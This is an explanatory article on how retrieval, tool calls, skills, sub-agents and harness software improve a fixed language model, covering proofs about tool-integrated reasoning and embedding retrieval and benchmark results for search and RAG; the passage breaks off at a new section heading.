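# How much tools, retrieval and agent software add to AI models without a new base model

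## How a system is built around a language model that stays the same

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers can improve these products by training a new model, which is slow and very expensive. They can also keep the same model and change the documents it reads, the tools it can use, and the software that runs it repeatedly until a job is finished. Researchers disagree about how much these changes add, and about whether they could bring AI into most of today's paid work.

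The model itself consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that together determine which text comes next. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Models read and write in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average token for its Claude models at about 3.5 English characters. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, and it includes both the model's input and its output. When a model answers, it can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window.

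In the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The result is the base model. Base models follow instructions poorly, so developers train them further. This post-training changes the weights through methods such as fine-tuning, where the model learns from example texts, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

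After training, developers have three main ways to extend the model. One is to give it text to read. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages in an outside store, such as a company's files, and places them in the context window with the user's question. Another is to let it call tools. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The model produces only that text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search or program, and puts the result into the context window.

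The remaining addition is the harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. Many authors call it a "scaffold". *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. The harness matters so much because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026) points out that any continuity in a long job comes from what the surrounding loop puts back into the prompt.

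### A search and a sum, step by step

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant what it will cost to take 23 children and 4 adults to the city aquarium at today's prices. The example is invented, but its mechanics are the ones *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of two tools named `search` and `calculate`, and the teacher's question. The model reads this and writes a line or two of reasoning (today's prices are not in the prompt, and the weights may hold old ones). It then writes a tool call with the name `search` and the input `city aquarium ticket prices groups`, and stops, having produced only text.

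The harness recognises the call and sends the query to a search engine, which returns a passage giving the price as $14.50 for a child and $22.00 for an adult, with 12% off for groups of twenty or more. The harness appends the call and the passage to the original prompt and sends it all back to the model as one document. The model then writes a new call, `calculate`, with the input `(23 * 14.50 + 4 * 22.00) * 0.88`. The harness runs the calculation, appends the result, 370.92, and calls the model again. This time the model tells the teacher in an ordinary sentence that the visit will cost $370.92 with the group discount. Because this output contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop and displays the answer.

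A current model could do this sum without help, but a coding agent uses the same loop to run test suites and edit files, which no model can do by writing text alone. If the search had returned last year's prices, the answer would have been wrong even though the calculator made no error.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence, τ = (t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂, a₂, o₂, …), where t is a thought, a an action and o an observation. Only the actions reach the outside world, while the thoughts stay in the text, where they help the model plan and let people check afterwards what it was doing.

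Long runs use many tokens because every step sends the model the whole history again. If the prompt starts at s tokens and each step adds k, then n steps send n × s + k × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of n. A run of 100 steps that starts at 3,000 tokens and adds 1,000 each time sends 5.25 million. Real figures are of that order. In *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.7-Max wrote whole programs from scratch in a simple harness, averaging 104 steps, 3.98 million input tokens and 47,000 output tokens. Providers avoid some of the repeated computation by storing the results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, and Bolin describes how much care goes into keeping that beginning identical from call to call.

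### What a modern harness contains

Every request opens with a system prompt, the instructions that the harness sends ahead of the conversation. Anthropic says the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, covers how to use tools, behave safely and format answers. The harness also sends tool definitions, each with a name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. OpenAI's *Function calling* warns that these definitions count against the context window and are billed like any other input, and it suggests starting with fewer than twenty tools. Harnesses with many more tools can show the model a short list and load a full definition only when the model requests it.

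Most harnesses store memory in files. Claude Code keeps notes on a user's corrections and preferences and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever is smaller, at the start of each session. When the context window nears its limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces old parts of the session with a summary so that work can continue. The summary always omits something, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to put lasting rules in a file because compaction may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

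Harnesses also load skills, which are folders containing a short description, instructions and sometimes scripts or templates. The harness shows the model only the description until the model requests the rest. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) reports on an earlier test, SkillsBench, which ran 87 tasks in 18 pairings of model and harness, with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the average score by 16.6 percentage points, though scores fell on 13 tasks. Skills that the model had written for itself did not produce a comparable gain, which suggests that much of the improvement came from human knowledge written into the selected skills.

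For large jobs, an agent can hand off work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is a separate run of a model with its own context window, and often its own instructions and a narrower set of tools. A sub-agent might read fifty files and return one paragraph, which keeps the files out of the main agent's context.

Finally, a harness can have the model make several attempts and keep one, chosen by majority vote or a scoring method. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues count both methods as parts of a harness. In an early example, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a web-browsing version of OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the best. People preferred the chosen answer to a single attempt by the same browsing model 68% of the time.

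Hu and colleagues tried to find out what individual parts contribute. They began with mini-SWE-agent, a bare harness in which the model can do little except type commands, and added one component at a time. Two models then attempted 200 tasks from ProgramBench, a test in which the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The changes in score, in percentage points, were these:

| Added to the bare harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
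|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents specialised for the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

To-do lists and skills helped a little, while sub-agents with generic software roles, such as "architecture design", lowered the scores. The gains from separate components do not simply add up. For Qwen3.7-Max, the gains from file tools and specialised sub-agents sum to 10.5 points, more than the full set achieved. Compaction looks bad here partly because any forgotten detail lowers scores on these tasks. But it cut the tokens the models read by more than half, and a session that has outgrown its context window cannot continue without it. These results come from one benchmark and two models, both with extended reasoning switched off, so the ranking of components may not carry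 over to other work.

### From RAG to coding agents

Researchers and companies developed the parts of such a system one by one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) connected a text generator to an index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages and gave RAG its name. WebGPT followed in 2021, with a text-only browser in which the model could search, click on links and quote from pages. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had models alternate between reasoning and acting, for instance by looking things up in Wikipedia partway through an argument. The aquarium example follows that pattern. Many papers on tool use came out in 2023. The bibliography of *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists *Toolformer*, about models that teach themselves to use tools, and *ToolLLM*, which aimed to help models use more than 16,000 real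 software services. Model makers then built tool calling into their own products, so that a developer only has to describe a tool and the model returns a well-formed call. With the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and services, developers no longer had to write a new connector for every pairing. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now combine all of these parts to search a body of code, edit it, run the tests, read the errors and try again.

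### Three meanings of "no new base model"

All of these systems improved on what a model could do alone, and none needed a new base model. But "without a new base model" can describe three quite different situations.

In the strictest case, the model's weights stay the same and only the prompt, the tools or the loop changes. The ProgramBench comparison was of this kind, and so is ordinary RAG today, which puts the retrieved text into the prompt.

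Some systems change the model slightly by fine-tuning it to use a tool. GPT-3 had not learned the format of the browser commands, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model to imitate them. Lewis and colleagues also used fine-tuning in the original RAG system, although people often describe RAG as a way to leave the model unchanged. They kept the index fixed but fine-tuned both the text generator and the component that turns a question into a search query.

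Another method is large-scale reinforcement learning with tools, in which a model practises searching, coding and recovering from its own errors in working environments. Guo and colleagues see a general shift of planning, tool use and checking from the harness into the model's weights. Commercial models have already had such training. Anthropic says that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain tools, and that Claude therefore calls those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. The model that customers use has changed a great deal, even though the base model may be the same.

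Many reported gains combine the effects of several changes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the best version of WebGPT gave true and informative answers 54% of the time and beat plain GPT-3. That version added web access, imitation training and choosing the best of 64 attempts, so the comparison with GPT-3 can't show how much each contributed.

In recent results, the effects of software and training can be harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well inside Claude Code. They speculate that Anthropic may gain from training the models in that harness, though their data cannot confirm it. If that is right, an experiment that freezes the weights and swaps the harness would credit the software with gains that came from training. Training can also make a harness look less useful. Hu and colleagues suspect that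 developers have trained recent models specifically on the popular task of repairing reported bugs, which would leave an elaborate harness with less to add. A frozen-weights experiment can therefore measure what a harness adds to a particular model in its current state, but not what it would have added to a base model that had never been trained to use tools. A tally of AI progress will depend on whether that training counts as part of the model or as one of the additions.

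## What can be proved about models with tools and retrieval

A proof can separate the effect of software from that of training by assuming that two systems contain the same model and only one of them has a tool. Lin and Xu (2025) took this approach in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, where they set out to prove that a Python interpreter lets a language model reach some solutions that it could not realistically produce by writing text alone. Other researchers have proved results about stored facts, external memory and document search. All of these results depend a good deal on their assumptions.

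### Answers that a model could only guess

A trajectory is one complete run, from the prompt to the final answer, including anything a tool returns. Lin and Xu define a model's support, for a prompt x, as the set of trajectories y that have any chance at all of appearing:

supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

This set is too generous to be of much use. A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability, however tiny, so in principle it could type out any text whatever. The empirical support keeps only the trajectories whose probability reaches some threshold ε:

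supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

The definitions come from Wu and colleagues, who studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They proved that this training cannot add to a model's support, the set of solutions the model has some chance of producing. It can only shift probability among those solutions, a limit they call the "invisible leash".

To show that a tool escapes this limit, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer whenever the question recurs. Suppose a task requires the oracle's answer. A model with access gets it in one call. A model without access has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. The two systems are otherwise identical, so for a correct trajectory y*

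q_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) × 2^−m

and a large enough m pushes the left side below any threshold.

If m = 20 and the model with the tool completes the task in 90% of runs, its chance without the tool is 0.9 / 1,048,576, or about 0.00000086. With ε at 1%, the solution is within the empirical support of the model with the tool but far outside that of the text-only model. The text-only model would need roughly 800,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

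Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search, although real tools are not random oracles. If neither a model's weights nor its prompt contain an aquarium's current ticket price, the model can't work it out by reasoning and can only guess. The less predictable the missing text is, the less likely the guess is to be right.

### Computations too long to write out

For most computation, though, a model could in principle work through the steps in prose. Lin and Xu's other theorem concerns how long that would take. They set a budget B for the total number of tokens in a trajectory, including the prompt and the tool's inputs and outputs. They then group together trajectories that carry out the same algorithm. An algorithm belongs to the model's feasible support under B if the model can produce at least one trajectory in its group within the budget.

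A model can write a loop that checks every whole number up to n in a few dozen tokens, whether n is a thousand or ten million. Writing out ten million checks in prose, at ten tokens each, would take 100 million tokens. Lin and Xu capped responses at 16,384 tokens in their experiments, enough for about 1,600 checks. Since the prose grows in proportion to n and the code does not, every token limit has some problem size beyond which only the code fits.

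The argument measures feasibility in tokens and ignores computing time, so a program that would take a thousand years to run can still be classed as feasible. The input can also use up the token budget. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and pasting them all into the prompt instead of leaving them in a file eliminates the saving. More importantly, the theorem applies to carrying out a particular algorithm, and a model may be able to reach the same answer another way. A model without tools cannot add the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time, but it can get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

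### What a system could do and what a trained model does

Both theorems rely on an inclusion step, the claim that a system with a tool can do everything the text-only system can because it can ignore the tool. This is true of what the system could do, but a trained model has a single policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses what to write. One policy cannot both always ignore the tool and call it when needed, so the two halves of the proof describe different policies and cannot both apply to the same trained model.

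Suppose a text-only model finds a certain solution in 1.2% of its runs, and the threshold for empirical support, ε, is 1%. If the model gains an interpreter that it uses in half its runs, and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, the solution's probability falls to 0.6%. A particular model can therefore lose solutions from its empirical support when it gains a tool.

Lin and Xu tested their theory on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, letting it run Python, then compared it with plain Qwen3-8B working only in text. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on 512 especially hard problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

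| Test | With Python, k = 1 | Text only, k = 1 | With Python, k = 256 | Text only, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

On the Omni-MATH set, with 256 attempts per problem for each model, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The 1.8% is a small loss, but the inclusion step seems to rule out any loss of this kind.

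The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of training, since only the model with Python had the extra reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model in the same way, but their pass@k results use the text-only model without that training. They point out that, in earlier work, reinforcement learning in text alone raised single-attempt scores, but the trained model eventually fell behind the original as k grew. Here the model with Python still led at 256 attempts, which makes it more likely that the tool was responsible, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

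The advantage was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about 9 points on the most abstract ones. In one geometry problem, the model derived an equation without code, then wrote a short program to test it for all 10,000 possible pairs of side counts. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage early use of code, the average number of tool calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change detectably.

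### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

For retrieval, the corresponding proof compares memorising facts with looking them up. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Their lower bound comes from counting. A model with P weights of b bits each can be in at most 2^(bP) different states. If it is to store any possible table of facts, it needs at least one state per table, which gives

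P ≥ (number of names / b) × Σ log₂(number of possible values of each attribute)

The weights required therefore grow in proportion to the facts stored.

In the experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each invented person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which together take about 31.2 bits to store. They cite measurements suggesting that language models store about 2 bits per weight in practice, so a million people would need about 15.6 million weights. By the same arithmetic, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 500 million such people. The number of weights does limit how many facts a model can store, but the limit is high enough that when a current model lacks a fact, the more likely reason is that its training data rarely or never contained it.

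Looking facts up removes the limit that a model's size puts on how many facts it can supply. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, needs at most eight layers to identify which attribute of a person a question concerns, copy the person's name into a database query and copy the result into an answer. The transformer's size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people. The proof assumes that the database returns the right value for every well-formed query, so it doesn't cover the difficulty of finding the right record.

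Tiny models trained from scratch behaved much as predicted. Models that memorised facts needed about eight more weights for each extra fact, while the number of weights needed by models with a database levelled off at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, even the models with a database tended to memorise their training examples, and they did badly on new databases. Fine-tuning larger, already trained models to memorise thousands of facts lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. Teaching the same models to query a database left those scores almost unchanged.

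Later work found more problems with writing facts into weights. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), Qwen3-4B recalled all 30 newly trained facts when the wording matched its training, but only half when the wording changed. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned twenty facts in sequence. Varied training examples helped them use a fact in new questions, and whether they kept it depended on how the later facts were trained.

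Lookup can also fail. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), keyword search succeeded on 86% of questions that require combining two facts, but on only 68% when the collection included 200,000 distractors. A model with the facts in its weights, given a single retrieved sentence, reached 96%. The choice between storing facts and looking them up is therefore less clear-cut than the theorems imply.

### Unlimited memory and universal computation

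A model with a limited context window can distinguish only finitely many inputs, which restricts the computations it can perform alone. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that adding an external memory removes this restriction without changing the model's weights. The proof uses a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program a computer can run.

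The machine he chose has 15 internal states and two symbols. At each step, ordinary software fetches the prompt for the current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current tape position. The model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the software stores all three. In state A with a 0 on the tape, for example, the correct reply is to write 0, move right and go to state B. Schuurmans ran all 29 distinct cases, and the model got every one right. He limited the software to very simple text matching so that it could not do the computing itself.

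A model can reach the same universality with text alone, so the result does not give tools an advantage. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and no separate memory. The model added its output to the end of a growing sequence as the context window moved along it, and one prompt got the model to apply all 2,027 rules correctly. The sequence, most of which is outside the window at any moment, serves as the endless tape.

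Universality also has little bearing on usefulness. A person wrote the program in both cases, and a computation that takes one model call per tape symbol is extremely slow. Schuurmans reports that the behaviour was brittle, that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

### What a search by vectors can miss

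The theorems in favour of lookup take correct retrieval for granted. Many RAG systems search by embedding, which turns each document and each question into a vector, a list of d numbers, and returns the k documents whose vectors best match the question's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large d must be if some question is to return every possible set of k documents out of n. They require each relevant document to outscore each irrelevant one by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. The questions for different sets must then point in clearly different directions, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many. The result is

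d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000, and the largest research models about 4,096.

To see whether this matters in practice, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. Its 50,000 short documents list things that invented people like, and its 1,000 questions take the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25, a classic keyword search method, came close to a perfect score, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms. In a version with only 46 documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all of them at once and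 answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

Weller and colleagues found that freely adjusted vectors, not tied to any text, could solve the 46-document version of LIMIT in 12 dimensions, yet real models with thousands of dimensions failed it. LIMIT therefore doesn't show that vectors of current sizes are too small. The models' failure must come from something in how they learn to represent text.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026), a reply from MIT, weakened the theoretical case as well. It starts from an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to retrieve any set of k documents if any positive margin is acceptable. Pairs therefore need only five dimensions, however many documents there are. For a million documents, though, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which rounding would reduce to zero.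 The paper's own theorem concerns the best margin possible in any number of dimensions, roughly 1/(2√k). Reaching a margin of that order in a collection of n documents takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), which grows very slowly with n. For sets of a thousand documents, a margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions, so the figure of 3,296 describes a requirement that no embedding could meet.

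Weller and colleagues had also extrapolated from their freely adjusted vectors that 4,096 dimensions would handle all pairs among at most 250 million documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training objective and needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The earlier estimate therefore reflected the training method at least as much as geometry. Neither group's theorem limits an agent that can search again with different wording, or pass a long list of candidates to a model that reads them.

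### From what is possible to how much is gained

None of these theorems can predict a benchmark score. If a tool matters on a share s of tasks and raises success on them from a to b, the overall gain is s × (b − a), minus any losses the tool causes on other tasks. The proofs can show that a is close to zero for certain tasks, and that b could be close to one if the model makes the right call and the tool returns the right result, but they don't give a value for s. If 5% of an office's questions depend on a figure found only in its database, perfect lookup adds at most 5 percentage points. In practice b is also uncertain, especially in long jobs where errors compound over many calls.

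Theory offers some guidance on which gains will last. A better base model cannot deduce this morning's stock level from last year's training data, so the benefit of looking it up should persist as models improve. Using a tool to save tokens on a long computation is less likely to remain useful, because a stronger model may find a shortcut that makes the computation unnecessary.

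## Experiments that give a fixed model documents to read

The theorems about lookup assume that the model always receives the right text. In practice, software has to find that text among thousands or billions of passages, and the model has to pick it out and use it. Only experiments can show how often these steps all succeed.

### From a question to an answer

A standard RAG system prepares its document store in advance. It splits each document into passages, because one vector would describe a whole book poorly and the book might not fit in the context window. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words. Splitting can separate a passage from context it needs. For example, a passage that begins "It opened in 1932" is of little use if the name of the bridge is in the previous passage. The software then stores an embedding vector for each passage in an index.

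When the system receives a question, it looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Large systems use approximate methods that find most of the best matches without checking every passage. A search that uses vectors of limited length cannot return every possible combination of documents, so many systems also run a keyword search.

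Some systems then rerank the best fifty or hundred passages with a reranker, a model that takes the question and one passage together and scores the match. It can give a low score to a passage about repairs to a bridge when the question is about the bridge's opening, but it is too slow to run on the whole store. Finally, the harness places the top few passages in the prompt and the model writes its answer.

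The original RAG system worked a little differently. It read each passage separately and combined the results. For a question x, a possible answer y and retrieved passages z, the main version of the formula is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor is the weight that the search gives a passage, and the second is the probability of the answer if the model reads that passage. To get the weights, the system raises e to the power of each dot product and divides by the total.

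Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the search returns two passages with dot products of 2.00 and 1.15. Since e^2.00 is 7.39 and e^1.15 is 3.16, their weights are 0.70 and 0.30. The first passage describes the opening in 1932. The second is about an extension finished in 1935. After reading the first, the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.90 and "1935" 0.05. After reading the second, it gives them 0.20 and 0.70. Then

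p(1932) = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69

p(1935) = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.245

and the system answers correctly. If the search had weighted the passages the other way round, "1935" would have won by 0.505 to 0.41, with the same model and the same two passages.

The formula also let Lewis and colleagues train without labels for the right passage, because making correct answers more probable also gave more weight to the passages that led to them. Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt and let the model weigh them.

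### Small models with large stores

In an early test, the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. Its text generator had 400 million weights. T5, a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval, answered 34.5% correctly.

They also ran an experiment that changed only the documents and kept the trained system's weights fixed. They asked the system about world leaders who had taken or left office between 2016 and 2018, using one Wikipedia index from 2016 and another from 2018. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly when the index matched the year in question, and 12% or less when it did not.

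A later system, DeepMind's RETRO (2021), retrieved text from a store of 2 trillion tokens and predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many weights. Meta's Atlas (2022) learned to answer Natural Questions from only 64 examples and beat a model fifty times its size by 3 points. Researchers can restate such comparisons as compute-equivalent gains. But these two systems and the earlier one all had special training for retrieval, so the comparisons measure the combined benefit of having the documents and learning to use them.

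### Factual questions with and without search

Today the model usually directs the search itself. It writes a query, reads short extracts from the results, then opens a page or rewrites the query, and continues until it is ready to answer. For example, it might find the name of a company's founder on a page about the company, then search for that name. Some agents search without an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search a folder of documents with ordinary terminal commands, much as a coding agent searches a program.

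In August 2026, Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four commercial models with their makers' own search tools, allowing at most two searches per question. Kale asked 783 questions about facts from before May 2024, which the models could in principle have learned in training, and 288 about facts that had changed since training, such as who now holds an office. Kale also ran the newer questions through a simple outside pipeline, which always fetched the top two Google results, had the model summarise their titles and extracts, and put the summary into the prompt.

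| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Newer facts, built-in search | Newer facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

On the older facts, search added 32 to 33 points for the two smaller models and 14 to 15 for the larger ones, which started from higher scores. GPT-5-mini with search beat GPT-5 without it. On the newer facts, the models gave correct answers only when they searched.

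With the same models, the simple pipeline scored 19 to 25 points higher than the built-in tools (last column). Part of the reason is that the built-in tools let the models decide whether to search, and the models did not search on 6% to 12% of the newer questions. The two set-ups also used different search engines, so the comparison can't show which part of the pipeline caused the difference.

Other recent tests found gains of similar size. Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) asked models whether claims about recently changed facts were true, and gave each model the same ten search results. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points across seven set-ups. How much a model gains also depends on how well it searches. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that the same search tool raised accuracy on French trivia from 47% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from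 51% to 63% for the older Llama-3.1-8B.

### Changing the search engine and the model separately

Questions that take many searches are harder to study on the live web because its pages and search engines keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a fixed version of BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. It keeps 830 questions for which people had confirmed the supporting documents, and mixes those with misleading ones on related topics in a collection of 100,195 documents. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

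The researchers then paired different models with two kinds of search: BM25 keyword search and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong embedding model.

| Model | Accuracy with keyword search | Accuracy with embedding search | Searches per question with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
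| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Better search helped every model, but the choice of model mattered more. Starting from GPT-4.1 with keyword search, changing only the search method added 21 points, and changing only the model to GPT-5 added 41. Changing both added 56, a little less than the sum of 62, because a stronger model can partly make up for a weak search engine by trying more queries. Keyword search had won easily on LIMIT, the test built to expose the limits of embeddings. It probably does worse on BrowseComp because the questions there describe people and events without naming them.

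Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents at once, with no searching and no misleading documents. Its accuracy rose to 93.5%. Qwen3-32B reached 83.3%, and about a third of its errors came from documents too long for its context window. The gap between the two models was 25 points when they had to search and 10 points when they were given the evidence. Their main weakness was finding the right text rather than understanding it.

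The models in this experiment are more than a year old, and newer ones search much better. The experiment is still useful because it separates finding documents from reading them, which shows where the improvement had to come from.

Small changes to the harness also raised scores. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening a document in full, GPT-4.1 rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B gained only about a point, because it used the tool on roughly one question in four.

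### New knowledge or better reasoning

Models can answer some questions in search benchmarks without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that, without tools and with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. Two models can therefore get similar scores with search even though one could answer far more of the questions without it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that it is hard to guarantee that any question requires search, because models differ in their training data.

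LiveBrowseComp largely prevents models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%, so their scores with search came almost entirely from knowledge they did not already have. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort on both.

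Search helped much less on questions that depend on reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, it added 5.8, 8.0 and 9.0 points to the scores of three models that already solved many of the questions without it.

However, reasoning makes search more productive. Chen and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20B at low and high reasoning effort, with the same weights and embedding search. At high effort, it searched 24 times per question instead of 2, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The extra correct answers came from facts in the documents, but the model needed more reasoning to find them.

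### Retrieval or a very long context window

Developers can also skip retrieval and put every document into the context window. This avoids the risk that the search will miss something, but the model has to read far more text. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes how the comparison changed as models improved. Llama 2 with simple retrieval and a 4,000-token window matched a version that read whole documents in a 16,000-token window, and used much less computation. With GPT-4 and a 32,000-token window, reading whole documents scored higher on several benchmarks but used far more tokens. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes the same pattern across eleven models, with weaker ones benefiting more from retrieval and stronger ones such as GPT-5 doing better with the full text.

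According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a well-tuned retrieval system that searches once can match pipelines with several stages if both have the same token budget, so the extra stages seem to add little. Keeping passages in the order of the original document also improves the answers.

Large document stores need retrieval because they don't fit in a model's context window. The BrowseComp-Plus documents average 5,179 words and total about 519 million, hundreds of times more than a window of a million tokens can hold. The documents needed for one question total only about 32,000 words on average, which many models can read at once.

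Retrieval works badly when the answer depends on nearly everything in the document collection. A question such as "how many of these 2,000 companies reported lower profits than last year?" can't be answered from a few passages. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests such questions on collections of up to 10 million tokens. Both long-context models and standard RAG systems did badly, while systems that kept a running memory as they read looked more promising. For these questions, a model needs a harness that goes through the documents in turn and records what it finds.

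### Research papers and medical questions

In scientific writing, retrieval has to support a long answer with many sources. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticises the draft and searches again to fill the gaps. Adding this pipeline to GPT-4o, without changing the model, improved the correctness of its answers by 12%. GPT-4o alone invented 78% to 90% of the papers it cited, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. When experts compared GPT-4o's answers with ones written by other experts, they preferred GPT-4o's 32% of the time without the pipeline and 70% of the time with it. The pipeline also had the model revise its drafts, so the gains did not come from retrieval alone.

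In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 7,663 questions from medical exams and biomedical research. Retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% over step-by-step reasoning alone, and brought GPT-3.5 to about the level of GPT-4. However, answering exam questions is a much narrower task than treating patients, and those models are now far behind the best.

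### Written procedures as documents

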